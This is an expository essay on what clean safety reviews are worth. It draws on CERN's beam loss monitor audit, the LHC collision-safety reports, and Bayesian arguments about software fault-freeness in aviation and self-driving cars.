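# The value of safety reviews that find no defect

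## What a review that finds nothing can change

A safety review is an organised search for defects, meaning faults in a system's design, construction or behaviour that could lead to harm. Pilots run through checklists before take-off, inspectors walk round factories, outside engineers audit designs, and software companies test programs before releasing them. Many of these reviews are clean, meaning that no defects are reported. People disagree about what a clean review is worth, particularly whether it makes anyone safer or only makes them feel safer.

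A well-documented case comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its Large Hadron Collider sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre tunnel. At full design energy each beam stores 362 megajoules, and a tiny fraction of that can wreck equipment if protons stray from their path. According to *Beam Loss Monitoring for LHC Machine Protection* (Holzer, Dehning and colleagues, 2012), one damaged magnet would cost about a million dollars and cause months of downtime. CERN therefore lined the tunnel with some 4,000 detectors that measure stray particles. If a reading exceeds its preset limit, electronics trigger a "beam dump", which steers the beam out of the ring to a place that can safely absorb it. In separate safety reports, CERN addressed the fear that the collisions themselves might threaten the world.

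CERN had already reviewed the detector system in 2008. In *The LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System*, Anjo, Bächler and colleagues (2008) found the design sound but would not endorse "blindly relying" on it while the limits were still provisional. In *External Review of the CERN LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System*, Zamantzas (2010), one of the system's developers, asked for a second review by outsiders, because the earlier auditors had all been accelerator professionals and parts of the code had changed since. Zamantzas argued that an audit would cost orders of magnitude less than the damage from a silent failure and would give CERN "the confidence to operate" the collider at higher intensity.

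CERN hired a Canadian firm, Critical Systems Labs, and three of its engineers spent four days at the laboratory in November 2010. The firm's *Review of the CERN LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System*, delivered in February 2011, found "with one minor reservation" no reason to fear that the system might miss a dangerous loss of beam. The reservation was about a processing chip with no complete backup, where a single failure could block a request to dump the beam. The engineers also made twelve recommendations, mostly about documentation, maintenance and human error.

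The engineers made that verdict conditional on five assumptions:

- CERN sets appropriate limits.
- It keeps up its operating procedures, including a regular electrical check of the detectors.
- Nobody disables a detector unless the proper authority has accepted the risk.
- CERN deals with the system's known limitations before it raises the beam energy.
- The proper authority accepts that the system relies on other equipment to learn what the beam energy is.

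The reviewers warned that any change to the design might invalidate their conclusion. They had not done a complete safety analysis or quantified the remaining risk, and they had run out of time for the code that manages the limits.

### Four kinds of review

A checklist is a fixed list of items that people confirm each time they do a job. CERN has automated something similar. At least once every 24 hours, its electronics compare the detectors' settings with a master database, test the line that carries requests to dump the beam, and vary the voltage on each detector to see whether it responds. These checks take about seven minutes, and no new beam can enter the ring until they are done.

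In an inspection, someone examines a system as it stands and compares it with how it should be. CERN's staff have done this by carrying a piece of radioactive caesium to each detector. An independent audit is a review by people who did not build the system and do not rely on its builder for their verdict. They read the design and the code, and they question the engineers. Independence comes in degrees. For example, Zamantzas, who had helped to build the system, recommended the auditing firm and argued that there was no time for a competitive tender. A test before release tries out a finished product before anyone relies on it. CERN's engineers test every new version of the program on their processing chips, and whenever they detect a fault, they add a test for it to the set.

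Each kind of review finds some defects and misses others. A daily electrical check will expose a severed cable but may never reveal a design error. An auditor who studies the design in November cannot know about a cable severed the following April.

### Risk, evidence and worry

CERN did lose a cable that April, and the episode shows why we need to separate three senses of "risk". Actual risk is how often the system, as built and used, would cause harm, regardless of what anyone believes. Evidential risk is the probability of harm that the available evidence supports. Worry is the concern people feel or report, which may or may not follow the evidence. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

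*Proposal for modification of HV interlock* (Effinger, 2012) recounts that work on the surface severed a high-voltage cable on the morning of 12 April 2011, nine weeks after the audit report. The detectors on that cable lost power, which left the collider less protected and raised the actual risk. Yet the operators had the same reasons for confidence as on the previous evening, and presumably the same peace of mind. The electronics registered the fault but were not designed to withdraw permission for a beam at once. The ring was empty at the time, and the routine check before the next injection exposed the problem and kept the beam out. Two days later CERN added an interlock to close what Holzer and colleagues call a "safety hole".

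The incident counts both for and against the audit. Critical Systems Labs had assumed that the routine check would continue, and that check caught the fault. But the hole already existed during the audit, and the auditors didn't identify it in their reservation or recommendations. The closest they came was recommending a procedure to make operators aware of faults promptly.

A review can lower evidential risk alone. No cable, chip or limit in the tunnel changed on the day the auditors delivered their report. But their review was thorough and had taken more than three months, according to CERN's *MPP meeting 24 June 2011* (2011), the minutes of its machine protection panel. When competent outsiders search that long for a way the system could miss a dangerous beam loss and have only a minor reservation, a missed loss is less probable given the evidence, whether or not anyone at the laboratory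 feels calmer.

When a nervous passenger takes a sedative before a flight, only the passenger's worry changes. The aircraft is the same, and the passenger has learned nothing about it.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, draw a related distinction between three purposes of safety work: improving a system, finding out how safe it is, and demonstrating its safety to others. One activity may serve several of these purposes. Demonstrating safety produces assurance, meaning confidence in safety among people who must make decisions about the system or rely on it. Zamantzas's "confidence to operate" is assurance in this sense, and it is valuable only to the extent that the evidence supports it.

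### A thousand systems

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems of the same type are defective, and reviewers examine them all. Their detection rate, the probability that they report a defect if there is one, is 80%. Their false alarm rate, the probability that they report a defect if there is none, is zero. They therefore report 80 of the defective systems and miss 20, while all 900 sound systems pass. Of the 920 systems with a clean review, 20 are defective, so a clean result should lower the evidential risk for a system from 10% to 2.2%.

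Before the review, anyone picking a system at random had a 10% chance of picking a defective one. Statisticians call that figure the prior probability, and they call the 2.2% that applies after the clean result the posterior probability. The link between them is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the system is defective, divided by its probability if the system is sound. Here a defective system passes 20% of the time and a sound one always passes, so the ratio for a clean result is 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

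posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a defect are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 1 to 45, or one defective system in 46, the same 2.2% as before.

Reviewers who catch only 10% of defects would report 10 of the 100 defective systems among the same 1,000 and miss 90. Of the 990 systems that pass, 9.1% would be defective. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9, so the odds of a defect fall only from 1:9 to 1:10. The owner of a system that passes gets the same certificate from either set of reviewers, even though a pass from the first set lowers the chance of a defect by more than three-quarters and a pass from the second lowers it by less than a tenth.

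False alarms matter less than missed defects to the meaning of a clean result, at least when they are fairly rare. If the better reviewers also wrongly reported defects in 20% of the sound systems, or 180 of them, 740 systems would pass and 20 of those (2.7%) would be defective. If reviewers report defects equally often in sound and defective systems, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean result carries no information.

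The effect of a clean review also depends on how common defects are beforehand. If 10 of the 1,000 systems were defective instead of 100, the better reviewers would pass 992 systems, 2 of them defective. The chance of a defect would fall from 1% before review to 0.2% among the systems that pass. That is again roughly a fivefold drop, but it is only 0.8 percentage points because few systems were defective to begin with.

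A defect also may not cause harm. Suppose a defective system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident in a given year and a sound one has none. The evidential risk is then 1 in 1,000 a year for an unreviewed system and about 1 in 4,600 after a clean result from the better reviewers.

CERN does not have 1,000 colliders, so the prior for a single machine has to be a judgement about how often systems built this way, by people this careful, have a serious defect. The detection rate also has to be a judgement, and Critical Systems Labs gave a figure for neither. The hole that the severed cable exposed suggests a detection rate below 100%. But the 2011 auditors noticed that CERN had no safeguard against someone mistyping a limit, and Anjo and colleagues had raised the same concern in 2008, so at least two sets of reviewers were able to see that weakness. We can conclude from this that the audit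 lowered the evidential risk, but we don't have nearly enough evidence to estimate by how much.

### Three comparisons

A good deal of the dispute about clean reviews comes from people comparing different things.

A review that finds no defect changes neither the system nor its actual risk. This is true of systems without defects and of the 20 defective systems that reviews missed.

A system that has passed review is less likely to be defective than one that nobody has reviewed (2.2% against 10% with the better reviewers), so anybody who has to fly in one of the two should choose the one that passed. Reviewers help people make this choice by sorting the systems, but they don't make the ones that pass any sounder.

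Comparing a reviewed fleet with an unreviewed one gives a different result again. If the owners repair the 80 systems that failed review, 20 of the 1,000 are still defective, down from 100. If they scrap the 80, 20 of the remaining 920 are defective. Either way, at the accident rate supposed above, the fleet goes from an average of one accident a year to one every five years. All of this gain comes from the systems that failed, but nobody could have known beforehand which those were, so finding them required reviewing the other 920 too.

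The gain also depends on somebody acting on the reports. If the owners file the 80 bad reports and change nothing, the fleet is as dangerous as before. According to Zamantzas, CERN had been working through 46 action points from its 2008 review. Yet the auditors in 2011 still knew of no control to stop a mistyped limit.

So an engineer may be right that a clean review did not change the one machine it covered, while a regulator may also be right that reviews prevent accidents across a fleet.

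CERN's audit doesn't fit any of these comparisons neatly, because the auditors gave advice along with their verdict, and people acted on some of it. Questions that arose during the audit led two of the auditors to work with colleagues at CERN and Cambridge on a computer-checked proof that the chips add up beam losses correctly (Ghafari, Kumar and colleagues, 2011, *Formal Verification of Real-Time Data Processing*). In *Summary*, Zamantzas (2011) told the machine protection panel that the audit had helped the team set its priorities, and presented a list of planned modifications.

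The system's later record has been good. By the summer of 2011, Holzer and colleagues had no evidence of a missed beam loss. After a decade of operation, Schramm (2021) re-examined the design and the failure data in *Dependable System Development Methodology and Case Study* and judged the system capable of its protective role. These findings support the auditors' verdict, but they are little evidence of whether the audit made the collider safer, since a sound system would have had much the same record without one.

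People disagree about the value of a clean review. Some treat it as evidence of safety, which is stronger the better the reviewers are at finding defects. Others think the risk is unchanged and only people's worry has changed. Sceptics who share Rae and Alexander's concern reply that the change in worry can itself be dangerous, because much safety work produces false assurance, meaning more confidence than its evidence supports. Still others see the value in what people do because of a review, such as preparing for it or taking more care afterwards. These groups differ over how likely the reviewers were to find a defect, how people behave once they hear that there is none, how much a second or tenth clean review adds to the first, and whether relief from worry is valuable in itself.

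## The view that a clean review is evidence of safety

Engineers who review the control software of a new airliner do not expect to find defects. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that finding one at that stage would cast serious doubt on the whole development process. Little of the value of such reviews can therefore come from catching defects. For Rushby and colleagues, the value lies in justified confidence that the software has none, and this is the strongest case for thinking that a review can be valuable because it finds no defects.

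DO-178C, the standard that certifiers use for airline software, sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would be minor and 71 for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Much of this work consists of reading requirements and code and comparing them, without running the program. Reading can reveal a defect, but it can't measure how often a program will fail, so it isn't obvious what the extra 45 objectives achieve. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the extra objectives strengthen support for the same claim, that the software has no defect that could cause the kind of failure in question. A program with no such defect never fails in that way, however long it runs.

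### From confidence to a safety record

Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that a system is sound. Let f be the probability that a defective system fails on any one use, such as a flight. A sound system survives every use. A defective one survives a single use with probability 1 − f, and n independent uses with probability (1 − f)^n. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

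chance of surviving n uses = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n

Suppose a system with a defect has a 0.001 chance of failing on each use (f), and it is used 1,000 times (n). Its chance of never failing is (1 − f)^n, or about 0.368. If the probability that the system has no defect (p) is 0.9, the overall chance of no failure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368, or about 0.94. If p is 0.99, the chance is about 0.994.

| Number of uses | Certainly defective (p = 0) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
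|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.937 | 0.994 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving p. The system is either sound on every use or on none, so p does not shrink with repetition as (1 − f)^n does. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. An assessor could be 90% sure that it will have no accident by showing that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability that the system is sound gives at least the same assurance, even over 10 million demands.

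A claim of soundness also applies to new uses of a program more reliably than a failure rate does. The failure rate depends on how often each kind of situation comes up, so it can change when a new customer uses the program differently. A program that is sound across a range of situations stays sound however often each of them occurs.

A clean review raises p, the probability that a system has no defect. In the earlier example of a thousand systems, a clean result from reviewers who catch 80% of defects raises p from 0.90 to 0.978. If f, the chance that a defective system fails on a given use, is 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses falls from 6.3% to 1.4%.

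Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby and colleagues suggest that a p above 0.99 might seem enough to meet that requirement, but that certifiers and the public will also want some protection in case the software has a defect. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a 10% chance of a defect that causes a failure on one flight in a hundred would probably seem unacceptable. Some evidence about f is therefore also necessary, and it has to come from running the system.

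### What testing alone can show

If a system with failure rate f goes through n independent trials that resemble real use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn). Setting this to 5% gives fn ≈ 3. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on f, a result known as the "rule of three". A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000. They don't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate passes a thousand trials 37% of the time.

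Airliners need far lower failure rates. The usual target for a critical system is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this target as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, because a system that failed at exactly that rate would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets the target, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

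Littlewood and Strigini ran into the same problem using Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running for another million hours without one is about 1 in 1,000.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Fixing defects as they are found does not make this kind of testing practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of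 six programs and estimated that finding just the last defect that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Computers have become much faster since then and can run huge numbers of simulated tests. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. Without the assumption that trials are independent, a longer run with no failures can even lower justified confidence, as Salako and Zhao showed in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). *CUBICS* (2026) still treats mileage alone as an impractical way to prove that self-driving cars are safe.

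Clean tests can support an extreme claim only if people already have good reason to believe it, and a thorough clean review can supply such a reason. Prior confidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed, as an example in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) illustrates. American drivers average about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, testers would need 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the assessors began with 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than American drivers, 69 million miles without a death would be enough.

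### Extending confidence as experience grows

Each failure-free use in service adds a little evidence that the system has no defect. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.001 as before, a defective system has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses, so if no failure occurs, Bayes' rule raises p to 0.96.

In practice nobody knows f, so Strigini and Povyakalo used the value that gives the least favourable prediction. That value lies between the extremes, because a defective system with a high f would almost certainly have failed already, making a clean record nearly conclusive, while a defect with a tiny f hardly matters. They proved that a prediction based on the least favourable value is never too optimistic, provided p is right.

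Suppose p, the prior probability that a fleet of cars has no defect, is 0.5, and the fleet has driven for a year without a failure. The chance of a second failure-free year is lowest, at 83%, if a defective fleet would have a 41% chance of getting through a year. If p is 0.9, the lowest chance is 97%.

This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then calculate the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

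Rushby and colleagues think something like this explains how airliners get approved. Flight tests before certification might provide 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million when they wrote. No one could predict a lifetime of safe flying from so short a record, but certifiers only need enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet, and so on.

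Rushby and colleagues call this the first scientific explanation of how such certification works. Littlewood and Strigini had been among the critics of such certification. In 1993 they objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could demonstrate one, settled for guidelines on good practice. By 2011 they were arguing that good practice is evidence of something else, the "probability of perfection" (p).

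Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet can safely grow on this basis. They call the amount of future operation for which the required confidence holds the "confidence horizon". For 95% confidence that there will be no accident, the required p is:

- 0.82 for as much operation again as the fleet has already completed
- 0.92 for five times as much
- 0.95 for a hundred times as much

By the last of these, nearly all the confidence comes from p and hardly any from experience.

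A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the fleet's total mileage grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the mileage takes only √6, or 2.45, times as long. With p at 0.92, a clean first year covers the next 1.45 years, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In one of their examples, production quadruples after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three more years to recover. A company that considered this drop too large could expand in stages.

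These cautious methods require more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the amount for several cases. In one, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough.

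That prior implies that most bad programs would fail almost at once, so a fairly short clean run is very reassuring, even though the prior looks pessimistic in putting the average failure rate at 50%. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities it gave to three ranges of failure rate. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, they needed between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands. The shorter run had seemed strong mostly because of details of the prior that no one had evidence for.

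With the simplest of these methods, a single failure proves that the program was not sound, so p falls to zero. The worst-case prediction also falls to zero unless the assessor has separate evidence that a defective program would fail only rarely. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because when a product that people thought practically immune to design defects fails, the normal reaction is to take it out of service and look for the cause.

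Evidence from earlier working conditions can still support a safety claim after those conditions change. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions support 84% confidence that a self-driving car meets its target. If the assessors have good reason to think the new conditions are no harder, 1,000 earlier scenarios in the old conditions raise that confidence to about 90%, where it levels off.

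### When a clean result is worth having

A review is useful for a release decision only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose that releasing a defective system does $100 million of harm on average, and that holding a system back for repair costs $20 million whether or not it has a defect. The reviewers catch 80% of defects and raise no false alarms. The table shows how much their review is worth to owners with different plans, before subtracting the reviewers' fee.

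| Chance of a defect before review | Plan without a review (expected cost) | Action if the review is clean | Action if reviewers report a defect | Expected cost with the review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release ($10m) | Release | Release anyway | $10m | None |
| 10% | Release ($10m) | Release | Repair first | $3.6m | $6.4m |
| 30% | Repair first ($20m) | Release | Repair first | $10.8m | $9.2m |
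| 30% | Repair first ($20m) | Repair first | Repair first | $20m | None |

An owner who would release the system whatever the reviewers found gains nothing from a review. If the owner would repair any reported defect, the review is worth $6.4 million. Without it, a 10% chance of $100 million in harm gives an expected loss of $10 million. With it, there is an 8% chance of spending $20 million on repairs and a 2% chance that a missed defect does $100 million of harm, for an expected loss of $3.6 million. All of the saving comes from cases in which reviewers report a defect, because after a clean result the owner releases the system as planned.

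When the chance of a defect is 30%, the review's value comes from the clean result. Without a review, this owner would hold the system back. A clean result, which has a 76% chance, cuts the chance of a defect to about 8% and makes release the better choice. Certification often works this way. For example, an airliner can't carry passengers until somebody has approved it. But the approval is informative only because a reported defect would have kept the aircraft on the ground.

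The review that was worth $6.4 million would be worth only $0.8 million if the reviewers were poor and caught 10% of defects. For the owner facing a 30% chance of a defect, a clean result would lower that chance only to 28%. The expected harm from releasing the system would then be $28 million, which is more than the cost of repair. The owner should therefore hold the system back whatever the review finds, so the review is worth nothing.

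### Where the number for p comes from

The case for clean reviews is weakest in its reliance on p, the probability that the system has no defect. Worst-case methods protect an assessor against mistakes about f, the chance that a defective system fails on each use, but a mistake about p directly changes the estimated risk. If an assessor puts p at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.9, the chance of a failure in 1,000 uses (with f at 0.001) is 6.3%, not 0.63%. Assessors can't observe p by examining the system, which is either sound or defective, so they have to base their estimate partly on experience with other systems.

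An expert's impression isn't a safe substitute for that experience. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see comparatively few products, and they rarely learn how reliable the good ones were.

One alternative is the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That probability is 92% after ten successes and reaches 99% only after 98, all on products similar enough to the new one to count. Even those successes are uncertain, because a past product may have had defects even if it ran for a long time without failing.

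Strigini and Povyakalo partly answer the last point. Assessors can replace "sound" with "so nearly sound that it would probably never fail in practice", a claim that a long record can support, and still make a worst-case prediction. This deals with doubt about the old products, but assessors must still decide whether the new product is like them.

Another approach starts from the reviewers' detection rate. If programs of a certain kind contain 0.1 defects on average before review, and reviewers catch 90% of them, 0.01 remain on average, so p is at least 0.99. Estimating both numbers requires data on how many defects past programs had, including those nobody found. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that such data were scarce and that, for example, nobody was counting how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

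Rushby and colleagues treated p as an open question and proposed two experiments to settle it. One was to ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives, and to say how many might ever fail because of a flaw those objectives were meant to exclude. The other was to count how many such systems had been used without ever failing. They acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses.

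Bishop and colleagues cite two systems that were expensively developed and verified but still had serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the control system for Ariane 5, a European rocket, was certain to destroy it. These cases don't show how often confidence in such systems is misplaced, because they are well known for having gone wrong. But they make it hard to accept an expensive process as sufficient grounds for a p of 0.99.

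The argument is most convincing for simple systems with many similar predecessors. Self-driving cars are neither simple nor well established. Because their software has already caused fatal accidents, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes a failure rate above zero and aims for "safe enough" instead of perfection.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the car's machine-learning software with a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, to justify stronger prior beliefs. Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful about this approach. They argue that a safety monitor's effectiveness depends on the particular car, so testers can't establish it separately. They expect their method to suit vehicles with limited tasks in enclosed places, such as trucks in a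 mine, and would apply it to ordinary cars in much more restricted circumstances.

Koopman (2022), in *SCSC Talk*, goes further and rejects "probably perfect" arguments for testing cars on public roads. Koopman objects that extending operation because of a clean record exposes other road users to undue risk while the evidence is still being gathered. The calculations of Bishop and colleagues can keep that risk below a chosen limit if p is right, but somebody still has to choose the limit on behalf of people who never agreed to take part. Koopman suggests building confidence through the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the car is safe, instead of through miles driven without an accident.

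## The view that a clean review leaves the risk where it was

In 2007 a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider blew apart during a test. Its designers at Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 also missed the error, so the design remained as faulty as it had been before them.

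People who think a clean review leaves the risk unchanged would say so even when the design is good. A review doesn't affect whether a design has a defect. If the magnet had been strong enough, four reviews would not have made it stronger. A report of no defect changes what people believe, perhaps for excellent reasons, but it doesn't change how the machine will behave.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, recalls that *Nature* printed a warning in 1969 that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might replace all natural water and end life on Earth. Researchers soon showed that polywater does not exist. It had never endangered anybody, even when the evidence gave some reason for alarm, so the research that ended the alarm removed no danger.

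Objectivists, as we can call people who hold this view, have to allow for one kind of exception, because a review can change the risk by changing whether people use a system. A clean result may raise the actual risk if it persuades the owners to switch on a machine they would otherwise have left off.

### What the word "risk" refers to

The objectivist case depends on what a risk is. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, distinguishes five common uses of the word, including an unwanted event, its cause, and its probability. Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability multiplied by the severity of the harm. They also tend to treat the probability as objective, as a frequency or a physical tendency rather than just a degree of belief.

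Frequencies give objectivists less support than they might expect, because a frequency is always measured within some group. In the earlier example of a thousand systems, 10% of all systems were defective, but only 2.2% of those that passed a good review were. Both figures are objective, and a system that passes belongs to both groups. Anyone who defines risk as a frequency and says that a clean review leaves it unchanged must explain why the larger group is the right one to use.

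Objectivists do better to treat risk as a physical tendency. A coin's shape and weight give it a tendency to land heads about half the time, whatever anyone knows about it. A defective system similarly has some tendency to cause accidents, and a review doesn't change that tendency. But on this view the 2.2% isn't a risk, because the defect is already either present or absent, so the system has no 2.2% tendency to contain it.

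People do talk about risk, though, when the facts are already settled and only the evidence leaves them open. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) gives the example of someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house, who might assess the risk that it contains asbestos. Jurors might likewise consider the risk that a defendant is innocent. Ebert and colleagues hold that a judgement about risk always refers to some body of evidence, normally the speaker's. On this account, risk is evidential probability, so a thorough clean review lowers it, and two people with different evidence can give different figures without either being wrong.

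The philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposed a third account, on which a risk is high if the world would need to change very little for the bad event to happen. He compares two hidden bombs, each with a 1 in 14 million chance of going off. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The other explodes only if a series of absurd events occurs, such as the Queen of England choosing to say a sentence in Polish during a speech. Pritchard judges the lottery bomb far riskier. This account would help objectivists, because a review doesn't change how close a disaster is. But when Ebert and colleagues described the bombs to 105 people, most thought the risks were equal, even though people tended to prefer the bomb that depended on absurd events.

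The main difficulty for objectivists is that nobody can act on a risk they can't know. Hansson imagines opening a revolver, checking it carefully and finding it empty. Somebody then points it at Hansson's head and asks whether they may pull the trigger. Hansson thinks it reasonable to refuse. An objectivist can correctly say that the revolver is either harmless or deadly and that the check didn't change this, but that doesn't help Hansson decide what to answer. Refusing makes sense because the check might have missed a round. A second careful look would make that less likely, even though it wouldn't change whether the gun is loaded.

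### The collider safety reports

The fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) are a good test of the objectivist view, because no report could change what protons do when they collide. Some people worried that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary atoms into more strangelets. In 2003 a panel appointed by CERN, the LHC Safety Study Group, found no basis for any conceivable threat. Ellis, Giudice and three other physicists (2008) updated the panel's work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* and agreed with it.

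Both groups drew on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth since it formed. A cosmic ray needs at least about 10^17 electronvolts to match a collision at the LHC's design energy. Such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth at a rate of 5 × 10^-14 a second. Over the planet's whole surface (5 × 10^18 square centimetres) and its 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10^22 collisions. Each of the LHC's two largest general-purpose detectors was expected to record about 10^17. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, about a billion.

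The comparison has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth. Two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues closed this gap for black holes with a series of arguments:

1. Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation, a process that physicists broadly accept but had not observed.
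2. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and billions would have built up inside them with no visible effect.
3. If they were both stable and uncharged, very dense stars would still have stopped them. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions. With five or six dimensions of space and time, the black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers still see them. With seven or more, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years.

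For strangelets, the LHC's safety reviewers relied on measurements from an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, and collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot. The reviewers compared the chance of making a strangelet at the LHC to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace.

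If these arguments are right, the collisions would have been just as harmless if nobody had reported them. The reports could change only the evidence, and critics doubted that they had changed it much.

Johnson first objected to who the reviewers were. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division. (Johnson says all five did, but the title page lists one, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow.) One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, had also written the main paper behind the black-hole argument with Steven Giddings, who was expecting to take up a visiting post at CERN. Disinterested experts were hard to find because, by CERN's account, half the world's particle physicists did their research there.

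Johnson also noticed that the case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might. The 2003 panel relied on Hawking radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it. Ellis and colleagues kept the Hawking argument and added others that would work without it, although Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on the Hawking argument. We would want careful reviewers to add such arguments, but Johnson is right that people who had settled on their answer in advance could produce the same pattern.

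In 2010 Ellis told a magazine that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis explained that every new speculation came back to the cosmic-ray argument. On that account, the verdict was predictable because the evidence was already strong. If the reviewers would instead have reported no danger whatever they found, the likelihood ratio for their verdict would be 1 and the verdict would be worth nothing as evidence. The arguments are public and other physicists can check them, so outsiders don't have to take the reviewers' word that the evidence is strong. A judge can't easily check them, and Johnson suggests that courts look instead at the reviewers' careers and culture, and at how many judgement calls their argument needed.

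Johnson accepts that none of this makes the collider dangerous, since neither a reviewer's conflict of interest nor a reviewer's report changes how protons behave.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk about the black-hole argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure as the probability of disaster. It is the probability of disaster if the argument is right, and the argument may be wrong. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then:

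P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose physicists argue that the risk is one in a trillion (10^-12), that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in their argument, and that the risk is one in a million (10^-6) if there is one. The total is:

(10^-12 × 0.999) + (10^-6 × 0.001) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-9

That is about one in a billion, a thousand times the figure the physicists argued for. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

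Now suppose a second team, good enough to catch half of such flaws, checks the argument and finds none. This roughly halves the chance of a flaw, and the total risk falls by almost half. Making the original argument a thousand times more reassuring would reduce the risk very little by comparison.

| Case | Argued risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
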